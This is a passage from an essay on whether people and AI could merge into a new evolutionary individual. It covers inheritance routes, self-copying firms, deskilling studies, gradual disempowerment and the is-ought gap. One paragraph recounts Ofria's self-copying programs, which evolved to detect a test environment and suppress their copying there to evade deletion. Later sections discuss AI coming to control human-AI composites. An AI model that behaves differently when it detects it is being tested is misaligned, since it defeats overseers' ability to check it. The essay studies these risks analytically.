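| 2. AI lineages | Yes, independently of people | It could, if AI lineages became reliably tied to human ones |
| 3. Inherited AI | Through copies that pass from parents to children | Yes |

Today's large language models broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but versions do not compete to leave offspring. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent". Such systems can still affect human evolution by changing which people have more children. He allows one borderline case, where institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend on the AI, but the AI still would not reproduce.

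In the second route, AI systems would copy themselves with variations, compete and evolve, and some might then form partnerships with people. This is the closest match to the origin of the complex cell, and it would bring the same conflicts of interest. In his essay, Rainey describes how hard even very simple evolving programs are to control. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that could detect the test environment, pause their copying there, and resume copying fast once back in the main population.

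Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, and his example of it is the child's copied device. In an October 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he calls the example "naive" but says it illustrates the principle. He also suggests firmer ways of making AI part of a child's development, such as connections to the brain.

The second and third routes can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, but the first cannot. Most biologists, however, also require that the parts in a transition once reproduced independently, which AI in the third route never did. Rainey answers that a component's origin doesn't matter as long as parents and offspring are now linked in a new way. One could accept that selection would act on such pairs and still regard inherited AI as a new human trait, acquired through culture. The draft's closest precedent among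 organelles is the peroxisome, a small compartment that cells build from their own genes and pass on when they divide. Peroxisomes have no evolutionary interests of their own, and Rainey calls such cases incomplete analogues.

Language raises a related problem for the third route. Every child acquires a language, usually that of its parents, and no human society could do without one. In the draft, Rainey accepts this but says that language falls short of creating a new individual because it has no interests apart from those of its speakers. Yet he also says that reliable transmission from parent to child "alone is sufficient" for pairs to inherit differences in fitness. By that standard, a person together with a language should already qualify. To exclude language, Rainey needs a condition that isn't one of Lewontin's. One such condition, which may be sensible, is the AI's ability to learn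 and act on its own.

According to the Max Planck Institute's announcement of *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper "does not predict that this will happen", which is much more cautious than "imminently realizable". The announcement also mentions a November 2026 workshop on the subject in Plön, Germany, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

### What would a child actually inherit?

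Most people who use AI today share a model with millions of others. When the developer replaces that model, parents and children get the same new version at the same time. Shared models therefore carry almost no inherited differences between families, just as mitochondria would carry none if one company replaced everyone's with an identical new set every few months.

Rainey anticipated part of this objection in his essay, arguing that the device and its operating system can change rapidly as long as children receive what the algorithms have learned about responding to their user. A personal AI's stored memories and preferences might survive a change of model in this way. But the inherited differences would also have to last until the child has children. If a child's AI lost 5% of its inherited distinctiveness each year, through updates and through learning from its new user, about 28% would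 remain after 25 years. If it lost 20% a year, less than 0.5% would remain.

People also switch AI systems. Suppose half of each generation gave up the AI they had inherited for a better-advertised rival. The rival could go from no users to half of the population in one generation without affecting how many children anyone had. In such a market, the AI that spreads is the one that attracts and keeps users, which may not be the one that is best for them. Similarly, in the model of Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, selfish symbionts did better when they could move between hosts.

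Rainey's imaginary law would help because it amounts to a ban on switching. One of the dangers he lists would be a more realistic scaffold. Religious groups or political parties could tell their followers to use only AI trained to support the group's goals. Children who stayed in their parents' religion would then use the same AI as their parents, and central updates would not harm heredity as long as each group's system remained distinctive. Religious groups also differ in how many children their members have. This may be the easiest way for people and AI to meet Lewontin's conditions. But selection would act on membership of the religion at least as much as on its AI, and belonging to a religion does not make a believer and a prayer book a new individual.

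### Children and generations

Selection favors some human-AI pairs over others only if they produce more new pairs. An AI that makes its users healthier, richer or better informed is not favored unless those users also have more children who inherit it. Rainey describes plausible ways AI might affect reproduction but gives no measurements of their size.

Selection among human-AI pairs would be slow even if AI had a large effect on reproduction. Suppose AI systems pass from mother to daughter, and women with one version have 10% more daughters than women with another. If each version starts with half of the women, the favoured one needs about 23 generations to reach 90%. At 27 years a generation, that is more than 600 years, and developers now release new models several times a year. AI can adapt to its user within days, as Rainey says in his reply about hammers, but this learning happens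 within a pair and does not speed up selection among pairs.

The slow pace of selection also weakens Rainey's prediction that the law would become unnecessary, because someone would have to enforce it until then. Rainey himself finds it hard to see how a government could sustain rules that force people into separate breeding groups, and he expects individuals to defect from them. A law about inherited AI might be less burdensome, but it too would have to last for centuries.

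People could become dependent on AI much sooner without selection, by growing up with it and never learning to manage alone. But they could still have children without AI, and those children could learn the missing skills if somebody taught them.

### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey (2026) suggests a faster kind of reproduction, in which firms produce other firms. Firms are separate, differ and compete, but they do not ordinarily produce offspring. AI could change this if it held a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, and methods of training and decision-making in a form that someone could copy. The copy could recruit new people elsewhere, and the resulting firm would resemble the first. Competition would then favour firms that reliably produce others like themselves. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

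In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna explains that firms seldom replicate now because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes so many resources. AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, could let firms replicate with few resources. The agents can learn from the people they work with and copy their own code, and the new firm can hire people wherever it still needs them. A firm that failed to earn enough could not replicate, so firms would differ in how many offspring they left.

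Schönfeldt argues that mixed teams of people and advanced AI agents could be more intelligent than teams of people alone, which would give firms that use them an advantage over their rivals. A stronger division of labour would then make the members more dependent on one another. Political and religious organisations might change in the same way if they also copied themselves. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary. They come from comparing the expected properties of such firms with the conditions behind earlier transitions, not from studying actual firms.

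Franchises already do something like copying themselves when they open new branches from a manual. But if head office keeps rewriting the manual for every branch, the branches don't inherit anything from one another. A chain of AI-run firms that all used one centrally updated system would have the same problem. For one firm to inherit from another, each would have to keep its own changes and pass them on to its copies.

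If they did, firms could go through many generations in a human lifetime, which would answer the objection about slow generations. But the people in them would not reproduce as part of the firm. A firm would hire its staff from the general population, and they would have children with partners who might work anywhere. When Rainey says that people would be selected, he means that firms would hire and keep them, but a person whom a firm dismisses may have as many children as one it promotes. Schönfeldt says that belonging to such a firm would raise the fitness of its members. This is clear for AI agents, which multiply when the firm does, but employees receive their share of the benefit as wages, which do not necessarily lead to more children.

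Selection could therefore shape a firm's AI and routines without making its employees parts of a new individual. The proposal that early human traditions formed an individual had the same problem, since people carried the traditions without being parts of the unit. Employees would become parts of such an individual only if firms also controlled who had children, or if people were born into firms as bees are born into a hive.

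### Minds, implants and reproducing units

An evolutionary individual does not need a single mind, or any mind, as an oak tree shows. Forming one therefore does not require the joining of minds that many people imagine when they think of merging with AI. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI composite could become a unit of selection without becoming what he calls a cognitive individual, and that people's thinking could become more closely joined with AI without creating a new unit of selection.

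Shi sets a demanding test for a shared mind. The person and the AI would have to maintain memories of events together over long periods, and each would have to be able to change what the other later recalls or infers. The shared memories would also have to be available for many kinds of task, and the person would have to be able to correct them. A navigation app can be indispensable to a driver and still be only an outside support. Shi ranks human-AI relations in five levels, with a shared mind at the top, listed as "not established". The lower levels run from using AI as a tool, through relying on it to organise information, to working routines and then shared records that make each partner's behaviour depend on their past together.

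In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Hochberg, likewise describe people and AI systems that learn from each other as closely coupled but still distinct agents. They add that a hybrid system no longer has to involve physical attachment, so even this close coupling does not require a brain implant.

Of the four kinds of merger, only the reproducing unit is a transition, but the other three could contribute to one. Heavy use of AI could do so if it affected how many children people have, and dependence could make the partners harder to separate. Rainey thinks personal AI systems may well become physically connected to people eventually, because a closer connection would make each new pair more like its parents. But he expects this to happen after selection on pairs has begun, so an implant today is not a sign that a transition is under way.

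## What position would people hold in a human-AI individual?

Phoenix's slogan, "eat the AI", compares people to the host cell and AI to the bacterium it took in. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey argues that these roles could be reversed, and that people who became parts of a human-AI individual might end up like mitochondria, "essential but subordinate".

### People as mitochondria

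Rainey claims that in every known transition the parts lost autonomy as the larger individual formed, though not all equally. In his account of the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that begins a union will control it. Once selection acts on whole composites, it favours whichever arrangement leaves the most offspring and is "indifferent to the origins of its parts". If composites did better when AI coordinated them, AI would come to coordinate them, and the fact that people had built it "would confer no protection".

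The argument depends on human-AI composites that reproduce, and none exists yet. It shows only that people could end up subordinate. By the same reasoning, people would remain in control if composites run by people did better, and Rainey does not estimate which outcome is more likely.

The comparison with mitochondria is also inexact. In Rainey and Hochberg's account, people supply both energy and reproduction, whereas mitochondria supply only energy and the nucleus controls their copying. In Rainey's example of the inherited device, parents copy their AI when they have a child, so at the start people control when both they and their AI reproduce, which puts the AI in the mitochondrion's position. People would be in that position only if AI gained control over reproduction, for instance by deciding who had children and with whom. Dating apps already influence that choice, but people can ignore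 their suggestions.

"Subordinate" can also mean either dependent on something for survival or controlled by it. A mitochondrion is subordinate in the first sense because it cannot live or multiply outside the cell. Someone with a pacemaker also needs a machine to stay alive but may run their own affairs completely, while a prisoner could live outside the prison but has little say over daily life. Most people would fear the prisoner's kind of subordination in Rainey's comparison. Mitochondria are no guide to that kind, because their ancestors never governed themselves as a person does.

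### De-Darwinization

In a transition, the parts lose the capacity to evolve in their own right, which Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinization". The cells of a body, for example, are nearly identical genetically, so selection among them has little to act on. Whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mainly on whether it belongs to the germ line, and hardly at all on whether it copes better than its neighbours.

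In his 2023 paper, Rainey imagines human groups organised like beehives, where a single lineage has all the children and everyone else serves it. Selection among groups would then de-Darwinize individual people and fit them into a collective that policed itself. Rainey thinks such a transition is almost impossible, and writes that it would be "truly horrific when viewed from the stance of currently extant humans". That remark is about human colonies, not pairs of people and AI. He expresses "intrigue" about those pairs, but also worries that governments or religious groups could manipulate what the AI passes on.

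A human-AI pair would not require anyone to be sterile, because both partners keep reproducing in an egalitarian transition. The people in such pairs would be partly de-Darwinized if the number of children they had depended more on their AI, or on rules about AI, than on their own inherited traits. This would not in itself harm them. Insulin treatment, for example, has made survival depend less on people's genes, and those who need it are much better off. A human beehive would be horrific because most people in it could not have children and would have to spend their lives serving those who could.

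### Would selection favour less capable people?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest a more direct threat to the parts of a collective. Intelligent parts may be more useful, but simpler ones are easier to control. Once a collective divides up its work, a part's general ability can be wasteful, or even dangerous if the part uses it to benefit itself at the collective's expense. They report that as members of social mammal groups become more closely related, division of labour increases and brains get smaller. Domesticated mammals also tend to have smaller brains and to be friendlier. Domestication may be a closer parallel for people than the mitochondrion is, since farm animals have brains that can shrink and another species controls their breeding.

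Human societies, by contrast, have so far made use of clever, self-motivated people, who move freely between overlapping groups, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out. A human-AI composite that relied on people's judgement would likewise do better if that judgement was good. Selection would favour simpler people only if AI supplied the judgement and people supplied something else, such as bodies or children. Such selection would also take many generations, so any loss of ability that appears within a few years must come from what people learn and practise.

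### Doctors after AI-assisted colonoscopy

The most careful studies of skill loss concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems often help by marking suspected polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

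In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study had no control group that never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the fall as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

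| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). Their results without AI were about the same as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences among the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly.

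For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figures give an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range. The Norwegian trial is some evidence against a general loss as large as the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement with practice may have hidden some loss of skill among the inexperienced ones. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

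### Students and writers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that teachers had designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the books-and-notes group. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked, and it was a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an existing skill.

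The evidence on writing is weaker. In a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. After the first session, most of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced, while most of the others could. People remember little of a text they did not compose, so this doesn't show that the ChatGPT users had become worse writers. Only 18 people came back for the session in which ChatGPT users had to write without it.

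Sánchez also reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a mistaken suggestion or missed a cancer. Training in how AI works did not prevent such errors. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis with GPT-4, now an old model, doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. These results matter more for people's position than a small drop in polyp detection. A person who can't tell when the AI is wrong has little control over the outcome, and a hospital that looked only at the scores would have a reason to leave the doctor out.

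### Why a lost skill is not a complexity drain

In a complexity drain, the parts lose structures and genes, and their descendants inherit the loss. A doctor who gets worse at spotting polyps still has the same eyes and brain, can practise again, and doesn't pass the loss on to their children. Mitochondria have also had well over a billion years to shrink, while a skill can fade in months and come back as quickly.

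Skills can still disappear from a whole society if nobody passes them on. Someone who has never learned to read a scan has no skill to refresh and needs a teacher, and after a generation or two there might be few teachers left. Books, recordings and the AI systems themselves would make a lost skill easier to recover than it was for earlier societies. But people would have to notice that they needed the skill and accept worse results while they relearned it.

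Losing some skills also does little harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite sailors who navigate by satellite and have forgotten how to navigate by the stars. They count deskilling as disempowering only when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, forgetting how to do long division matters much less than losing the ability to tell whether an AI's advice is good.

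### Losing influence without merging

People could lose their influence even if they never became parts of a human-AI individual. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this possibility "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, create and participate. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these things, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Changes in one area would speed up changes in another, as when companies that no longer need workers press governments for rules that suit them. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, because each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it.

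A cell usually dies if its mitochondria fail, so selection among cells keeps the mitochondria working. People in Rainey's composite would be essential in the same sense, which would give them some protection. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people stop being essential. Even mitochondria can lose this protection. The gut microbe *Monocercomonoides* was able to lose its mitochondria after it acquired bacterial genes for the last vital job they did.

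People could therefore lose control even if they refused to merge, which gives some support to those who recommend merging as a means of survival. But merging would protect people only if the merged unit still needed them. Because people could lose influence to AI without merging, such a loss would not be a sign that a transition in individuality had begun.

Sharma and colleagues looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They searched for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really theirs, or with actions that went against their values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked the AI to script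 their romantic messages word for word, and a few who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training AI to win approval may encourage people to hand over decisions, even without selection on human-AI pairs. The study mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, so it can't show whether people became less able to run their lives.

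In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe each change as reinforcing the next and leave out resistance. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, countries have adopted the same invention at different speeds, and fear of a change has itself altered what happened. This makes a steady loss of power less likely, though Jedlička accepts that resistance can also fail or lead to serious conflict.

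*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for when such a loss would be permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this test. Shareholders, for example, leave most decisions to managers but keep the power to replace them.

### Can people choose the terms?

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion could not foresee the outcome or bargain, and it could not leave once it had lost the genes it needed to live alone. People can do all of these things. They can decide which tasks to give to AI, practise working without it, demand the right to switch it off, and pass laws about who controls it. For instance, voters could reject or repeal Rainey's imaginary law on inherited AI.

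The right to leave means little, however, to someone who can't realistically use it. An employee who needs a brain chip to keep up with colleagues, as Phoenix predicts, has a choice only in theory. The ratchet in the model by Libby and colleagues is similar, because cells that adapted to life in a group did worse when they left it. People who want to stay able to leave would have to maintain the skills and institutions that make leaving practical, even while AI does the work better. Airlines do this on a small scale when they make pilots practise flying by hand.

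People also need to notice the transition in order to decide whether to take part. Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a transition involving AI could be hard to recognise, because AI begins as a product that people own and use. People would make a long series of smaller decisions about phones, schools and jobs, most of them sensible on their own, without ever being asked to vote on becoming part of a new individual.

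A union could also leave people more independent than mitochondria are. The algae in *Paramecium* and the luminous bacteria in squid can still live outside their hosts, and many partnerships of this kind have lasted for millions of years without becoming a single individual. Rainey says that if AI systems reproduced independently and formed partnerships with people, the result would resemble a mutualism in which each side keeps some autonomy. But the experiments on the algae showed that partial unions aren't always fair, so people who kept their independence would still need to monitor whether the arrangement was fair to them.

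According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey and Hochberg think that whether people and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on the decisions of societies, governments and institutions. Hochberg adds that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and yet produced "more complex and stable forms of organisation". That is true of the wholes that formed, but it is little comfort to the people who would become parts of one.

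Governments and institutions could also make things worse, as Rainey fears. A state that could require every child to inherit an approved AI would have great power over its citizens, even if selection never acted on the pairs. People's position would therefore depend heavily on who makes the rules and whether the people living under them can change them.

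## Is it an is-ought error to endorse merger because evolution tends towards it?

Biologists have found little evidence that evolution tends to produce new kinds of individual. Even if it did, and a merger of humans and AI came next, philosophers would have three objections to treating that as a reason to welcome the merger. People often confuse these objections. David Hume's concerns whether conclusions about what ought to be follow from premises about what is. G. E. Moore's concerns the meaning of "good", and the third concerns the word "natural".

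### Three different mistakes

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740, Hume wrote that writers on morals argue for a while about what is the case, for instance about God or human affairs, and then suddenly draw conclusions about what people ought to do. He asked them to give a reason for the change, since "ought" introduces something that was not in their premises. Later philosophers turned this request into a stronger claim, often called Hume's law, that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Someone who argues that people ought to merge with AI because life has moved towards larger individuals makes the is-ought error. The charge no longer applies once they add a value claim to their premises, even an implausible one.

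In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of defining "good" as some other property that good things have. All good things may share such a property, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way, but he argued that this property is not what "good" means. He tested such definitions with what philosophers now call the open-question argument. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would be as pointless as asking whether something more evolved is more evolved. But the question makes sense, and people disagree about the answer. Moore thought that every other definition of "good" would fail in the same way.

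A well-known weakness of the open-question argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or assumed that whatever is true of one is true of the other. His argument works against someone who says that a merger would be better by definition because it comes later in evolution, but it does not refute a philosopher who argues that goodness has turned out to be some natural property.

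The appeal to nature is the inference from "natural" to "good", or from "unnatural" to "bad". Hume thought it fails on each meaning of "natural". If it means "not miraculous", brain implants are natural, but so is murder. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme cruelty. If it means "not artificial", every deliberate act is unnatural, whether good or bad. Moore's next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, adds that Socrates and Shakespeare were hardly normal, and that people can value things they don't need to stay alive.

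A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, someone could argue that a merger would be natural, that everything natural is good, and that a merger would therefore be good. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument does not break Hume's law, and it does not define "good", so Moore's charge does not apply either. It fails because not everything natural is good. The philosopher Charles Pigden also separates the two issues in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics*, where he points out that Hume's claim about inference could be true even if Moore was wrong about meaning.

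### Spencer and Huxley

Herbert Spencer was the best-known writer in Victorian Britain to base ethics on evolution. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he traced the evolution of conduct up to people who live together in large societies. He concluded that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore replies that Spencer had tried to show only that cooperative conduct is more evolved, and seemed unaware that he needed a separate argument to show that it is better.

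Moore did not consider Spencer a clear-cut case, and thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a better example. Elsewhere in the same book, Spencer says that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, being more evolved is at most a sign of being better, and Spencer would have to show that more evolved conduct always brings more pleasure. Moore doubted that he could, because a small amount of intensely pleasant life might contain more pleasure than a huge amount of life barely worth living, so producing more life is not always the best way to produce more pleasure.

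Moore accepted that a person could connect evolution with ethics in three ways without committing a fallacy:

- by claiming that evolution has in fact made things better
- by using "more evolved" as a rough guide to what is better
- by using knowledge of evolution to find out what people can achieve, and how

Anyone who claims that evolution has made things better, or that it is a guide to what is better, must already have a standard of value, and so has little need of evolution as a guide. Even if evolution has improved things overall, some of its results may be worse than what came before, so people would still have to judge each one. Knowing how evolution works can help people reach a goal, but they need some other basis for choosing it.

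Moore also denied that evolution "from lower to higher" is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain conditions always lead to certain results. The rise of complex animals is something that happened on one planet because conditions there suited it, and under other conditions the same law could lead to human extinction.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had made a similar point in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on their surroundings, and if the northern hemisphere froze, the fittest might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley accepted that human moral feelings had evolved, but he said that immoral ones had too, and that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much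 as the philanthropist does.

Huxley went further and argued that moral progress depends on "combating" the evolutionary process. The struggle for existence often rewards people who push others aside, whereas morality requires people to restrain themselves and help as many others as possible to survive. This substantive claim about value rests on his assumption that people have a duty to make life better for one another, not on biology. He also conceded in a note that social life is a product of evolution, so his contrast is between two effects of evolution as much as between evolution and something outside it.

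### Prior's counterexample

Hume's law may seem too obvious to need a proof, but in its simple form it is false. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, who had defended the law in 1949, produced counterexamples to it in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of the same name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, reduces Prior's case to a pair of arguments. In simplified wording, one of them is:

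- The English often drink tea.
- So the English often drink tea, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The other is:

- The English do not often drink tea.
- The English often drink tea, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. The difficulty is whether to count the sentence with "or" in it as a moral claim. If it is one, the shorter argument has a moral conclusion, and its only premise is a fact about tea. If it isn't, the longer argument has two non-moral premises and concludes that people ought to be shot. Either way, one of the two is a valid argument from an "is" to an "ought".

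The same trick works for AI. The fact that mitochondria descend from bacteria entails that either mitochondria descend from bacteria or people ought to merge with AI. Nobody would take this as a reason to merge, and Pigden's reply explains why. The conclusion would still follow if "people ought to merge with AI" were replaced with "people are hedgehogs". Pigden proved in 1989 that such a replacement is always possible when a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. His proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", not a logical word like "or", so he has to deny that there is a genuine logic of "ought". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz later proved a similar result without that restriction. In his version, one can replace whatever comes after "ought", so the conclusion would follow equally well if its second half were "people ought never to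 merge with AI".

### Searle's promise

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" that does matter. In his example, Jones says to Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars." Jones has therefore made a promise. Making a promise means taking on an obligation, so Jones is obligated to pay and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Searle argued that each step depends only on facts and on what a promise is.

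Critics such as the philosopher R. M. Hare replied that Searle's argument works only for those who already accept that people ought to keep their promises. An outsider can describe a practice's rules without accepting them. For example, a historian can report that, by the code of duelling, an insulted gentleman ought to fight, and still think that he should not. Searle can derive "Jones ought to pay" from facts about promising if it means only that the rules of promising require Jones to pay. To show that Jones really should pay, Searle also needs the premise that people should follow those rules.

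Searle's argument would not help an advocate of merger even if it succeeded, because it relies on an institution whose members take on obligations by saying certain words. Evolution is not an institution, and nobody has promised to continue it.

### The form of Hume's law that survives

Russell's solution uses a standard way of interpreting "ought". Logicians imagine all the ways the world could be and mark some of them as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. Russell asks what happens to a sentence if we change which worlds count as ideal and leave everything else alone. "Mitochondria descend from bacteria" stays true, so it is descriptive. "People ought to merge with AI" is normative because it can change from true to false. People might merge in every world that was ideal before but stay separate in some of the new ones.

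Suppose that some descriptive premises are true, and that changing which worlds count as ideal would make a normative conclusion false. The premises would stay true, because they are descriptive. Since they can be true while the conclusion is false, they do not entail it. Descriptive premises therefore entail a normative conclusion only if they guarantee that it stays true whichever worlds count as ideal.

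The exception covers Prior's shorter argument, because the fact about tea makes the whole "or" sentence true regardless of what people ought to do. His longer argument is not a counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, are not descriptive.

Russell discusses another kind of exception in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. Many philosophers hold that people ought to do something only if they can. If so, "nobody can merge with AI" entails "nobody ought to merge with AI". Similarly, anything true in every possible world is true in every ideal one, and so ought to be the case. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, concludes from such cases that Hume's law is false as philosophers usually state it. Russell agrees that the inferences are valid and therefore adds the exception.

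Using this exception to argue that a merger ought to happen because it is inevitable would require that there be no possible world without a merger. That is a far stronger claim than Altman's view that the merge "probably cannot be stopped". Even if it were true, the conclusion that a merger ought to happen would give nobody a reason to welcome one. By the same reasoning, if everyone must die, it ought to be the case that everyone dies, but this is not a reason to welcome death.

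The surviving form of Hume's law is also less sweeping than people often suppose. Russell also proves, again with qualifications, that facts about the past never entail claims about the future and that particular cases never entail a general rule. Pigden points out that nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. Hume's law therefore does not show that values are mere opinions, and the claim that a merger would be good could still be true. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* argues that the thesis that matters is instead a metaphysical one, that non-ethical facts alone never fully explain ethical ones. But even someone who rejects that thesis has to say which facts would make a merger good.

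### What this does to the argument for merger

The third step of the argument from evolution was that it is good to continue life's movement towards larger and more complex individuals. If an advocate leaves it out, only the two factual premises remain, and Russell's test shows that the conclusion does not follow from them. We can keep every fact about cells, mitochondria and AI the same, and suppose that people and AI stay separate in all the ideal worlds. Both premises are then still true, but it is false that people ought to merge.

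With the value claim restored, the premises are no longer purely descriptive, so Hume's law does not apply and the argument can be valid. The argument then depends on whether continuing the movement is good, which biological evidence alone cannot settle. Biologists can tell us whether life has moved in this direction, whether a merger would be another case of it, and what would probably happen to the people involved. Those findings can help someone decide whether to merge only when combined with a view about which outcomes are worth having.

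Prior's longer argument also shows how easily a value claim can pass for a factual one. "If life has a direction, people should follow it" may sound like part of a description of life. It is logically equivalent to "Either life has no direction, or people should follow it", which has the same form as Prior's sentence about tea. Together with the factual claim that life has a direction, it entails that people should follow that direction. The "if" sentence contains the whole value claim, so anyone who accepts it as a harmless preliminary has already conceded the point at issue.

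An advocate could reply that the direction of evolution may be evidence of what is good without proving it, just as past sunrises are excellent evidence, but not proof, that the sun will rise tomorrow. But we can check a prediction about the sunrise by waiting until morning. To check whether evolution has been a reliable guide to value, we would have to judge its past results by a standard that does not come from evolution. By most people's standards those results are mixed, since they include friendship and music but also parasites and a cancer that has been spreading among dogs for thousands of years.

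### "Higher", "advanced" and "next step"

Writers who leave out the value claim often imply it through their choice of words. Spencer used "more evolved" and "higher" as if they meant the same thing, though Darwin's theory gave him no reason to. Moore notes that people of his time also supposed that "higher races" had tended to outlive "lower" ones, such as Native Americans, and remarks, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." People treated the ability to kill as evidence of superiority only because "higher" could mean both "surviving" and "better".

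Moore found the same ambiguity in "health". In a scientific definition, the word might mean the normal state of an organism, but in ordinary speech it also implies that this state is good. A writer can therefore show that genius is abnormal, call it a disease, and leave readers thinking it is bad.

Words common in writing about merger work in the same way:

| Expression | What it can mean factually | What it suggests |
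|---|---|---|
| A higher level | More layers of former individuals inside one another | A better kind of being |
| More advanced | Later in a sequence, or more elaborate | Improved |
| The next step or stage | Whatever comes after the present state | Something people should aim for |
| Left behind | Unchanged while others changed | A failure or a loss |

One can find a hidden value claim by replacing a loaded term with its factual meaning and checking whether the conclusion still seems to follow. "A merger would be a higher form of life, so we should welcome it" becomes "A merger would add another layer of nesting, so we should welcome it", and the conclusion no longer seems to follow. "Advanced" and "next stage" need not imply improvement, since doctors speak of advanced cancer and the next stage of a disease. Similarly, "left behind" need not imply failure, since bacteria could be described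 that way and have thrived for more than three billion years.

### Which advocates make the mistake?

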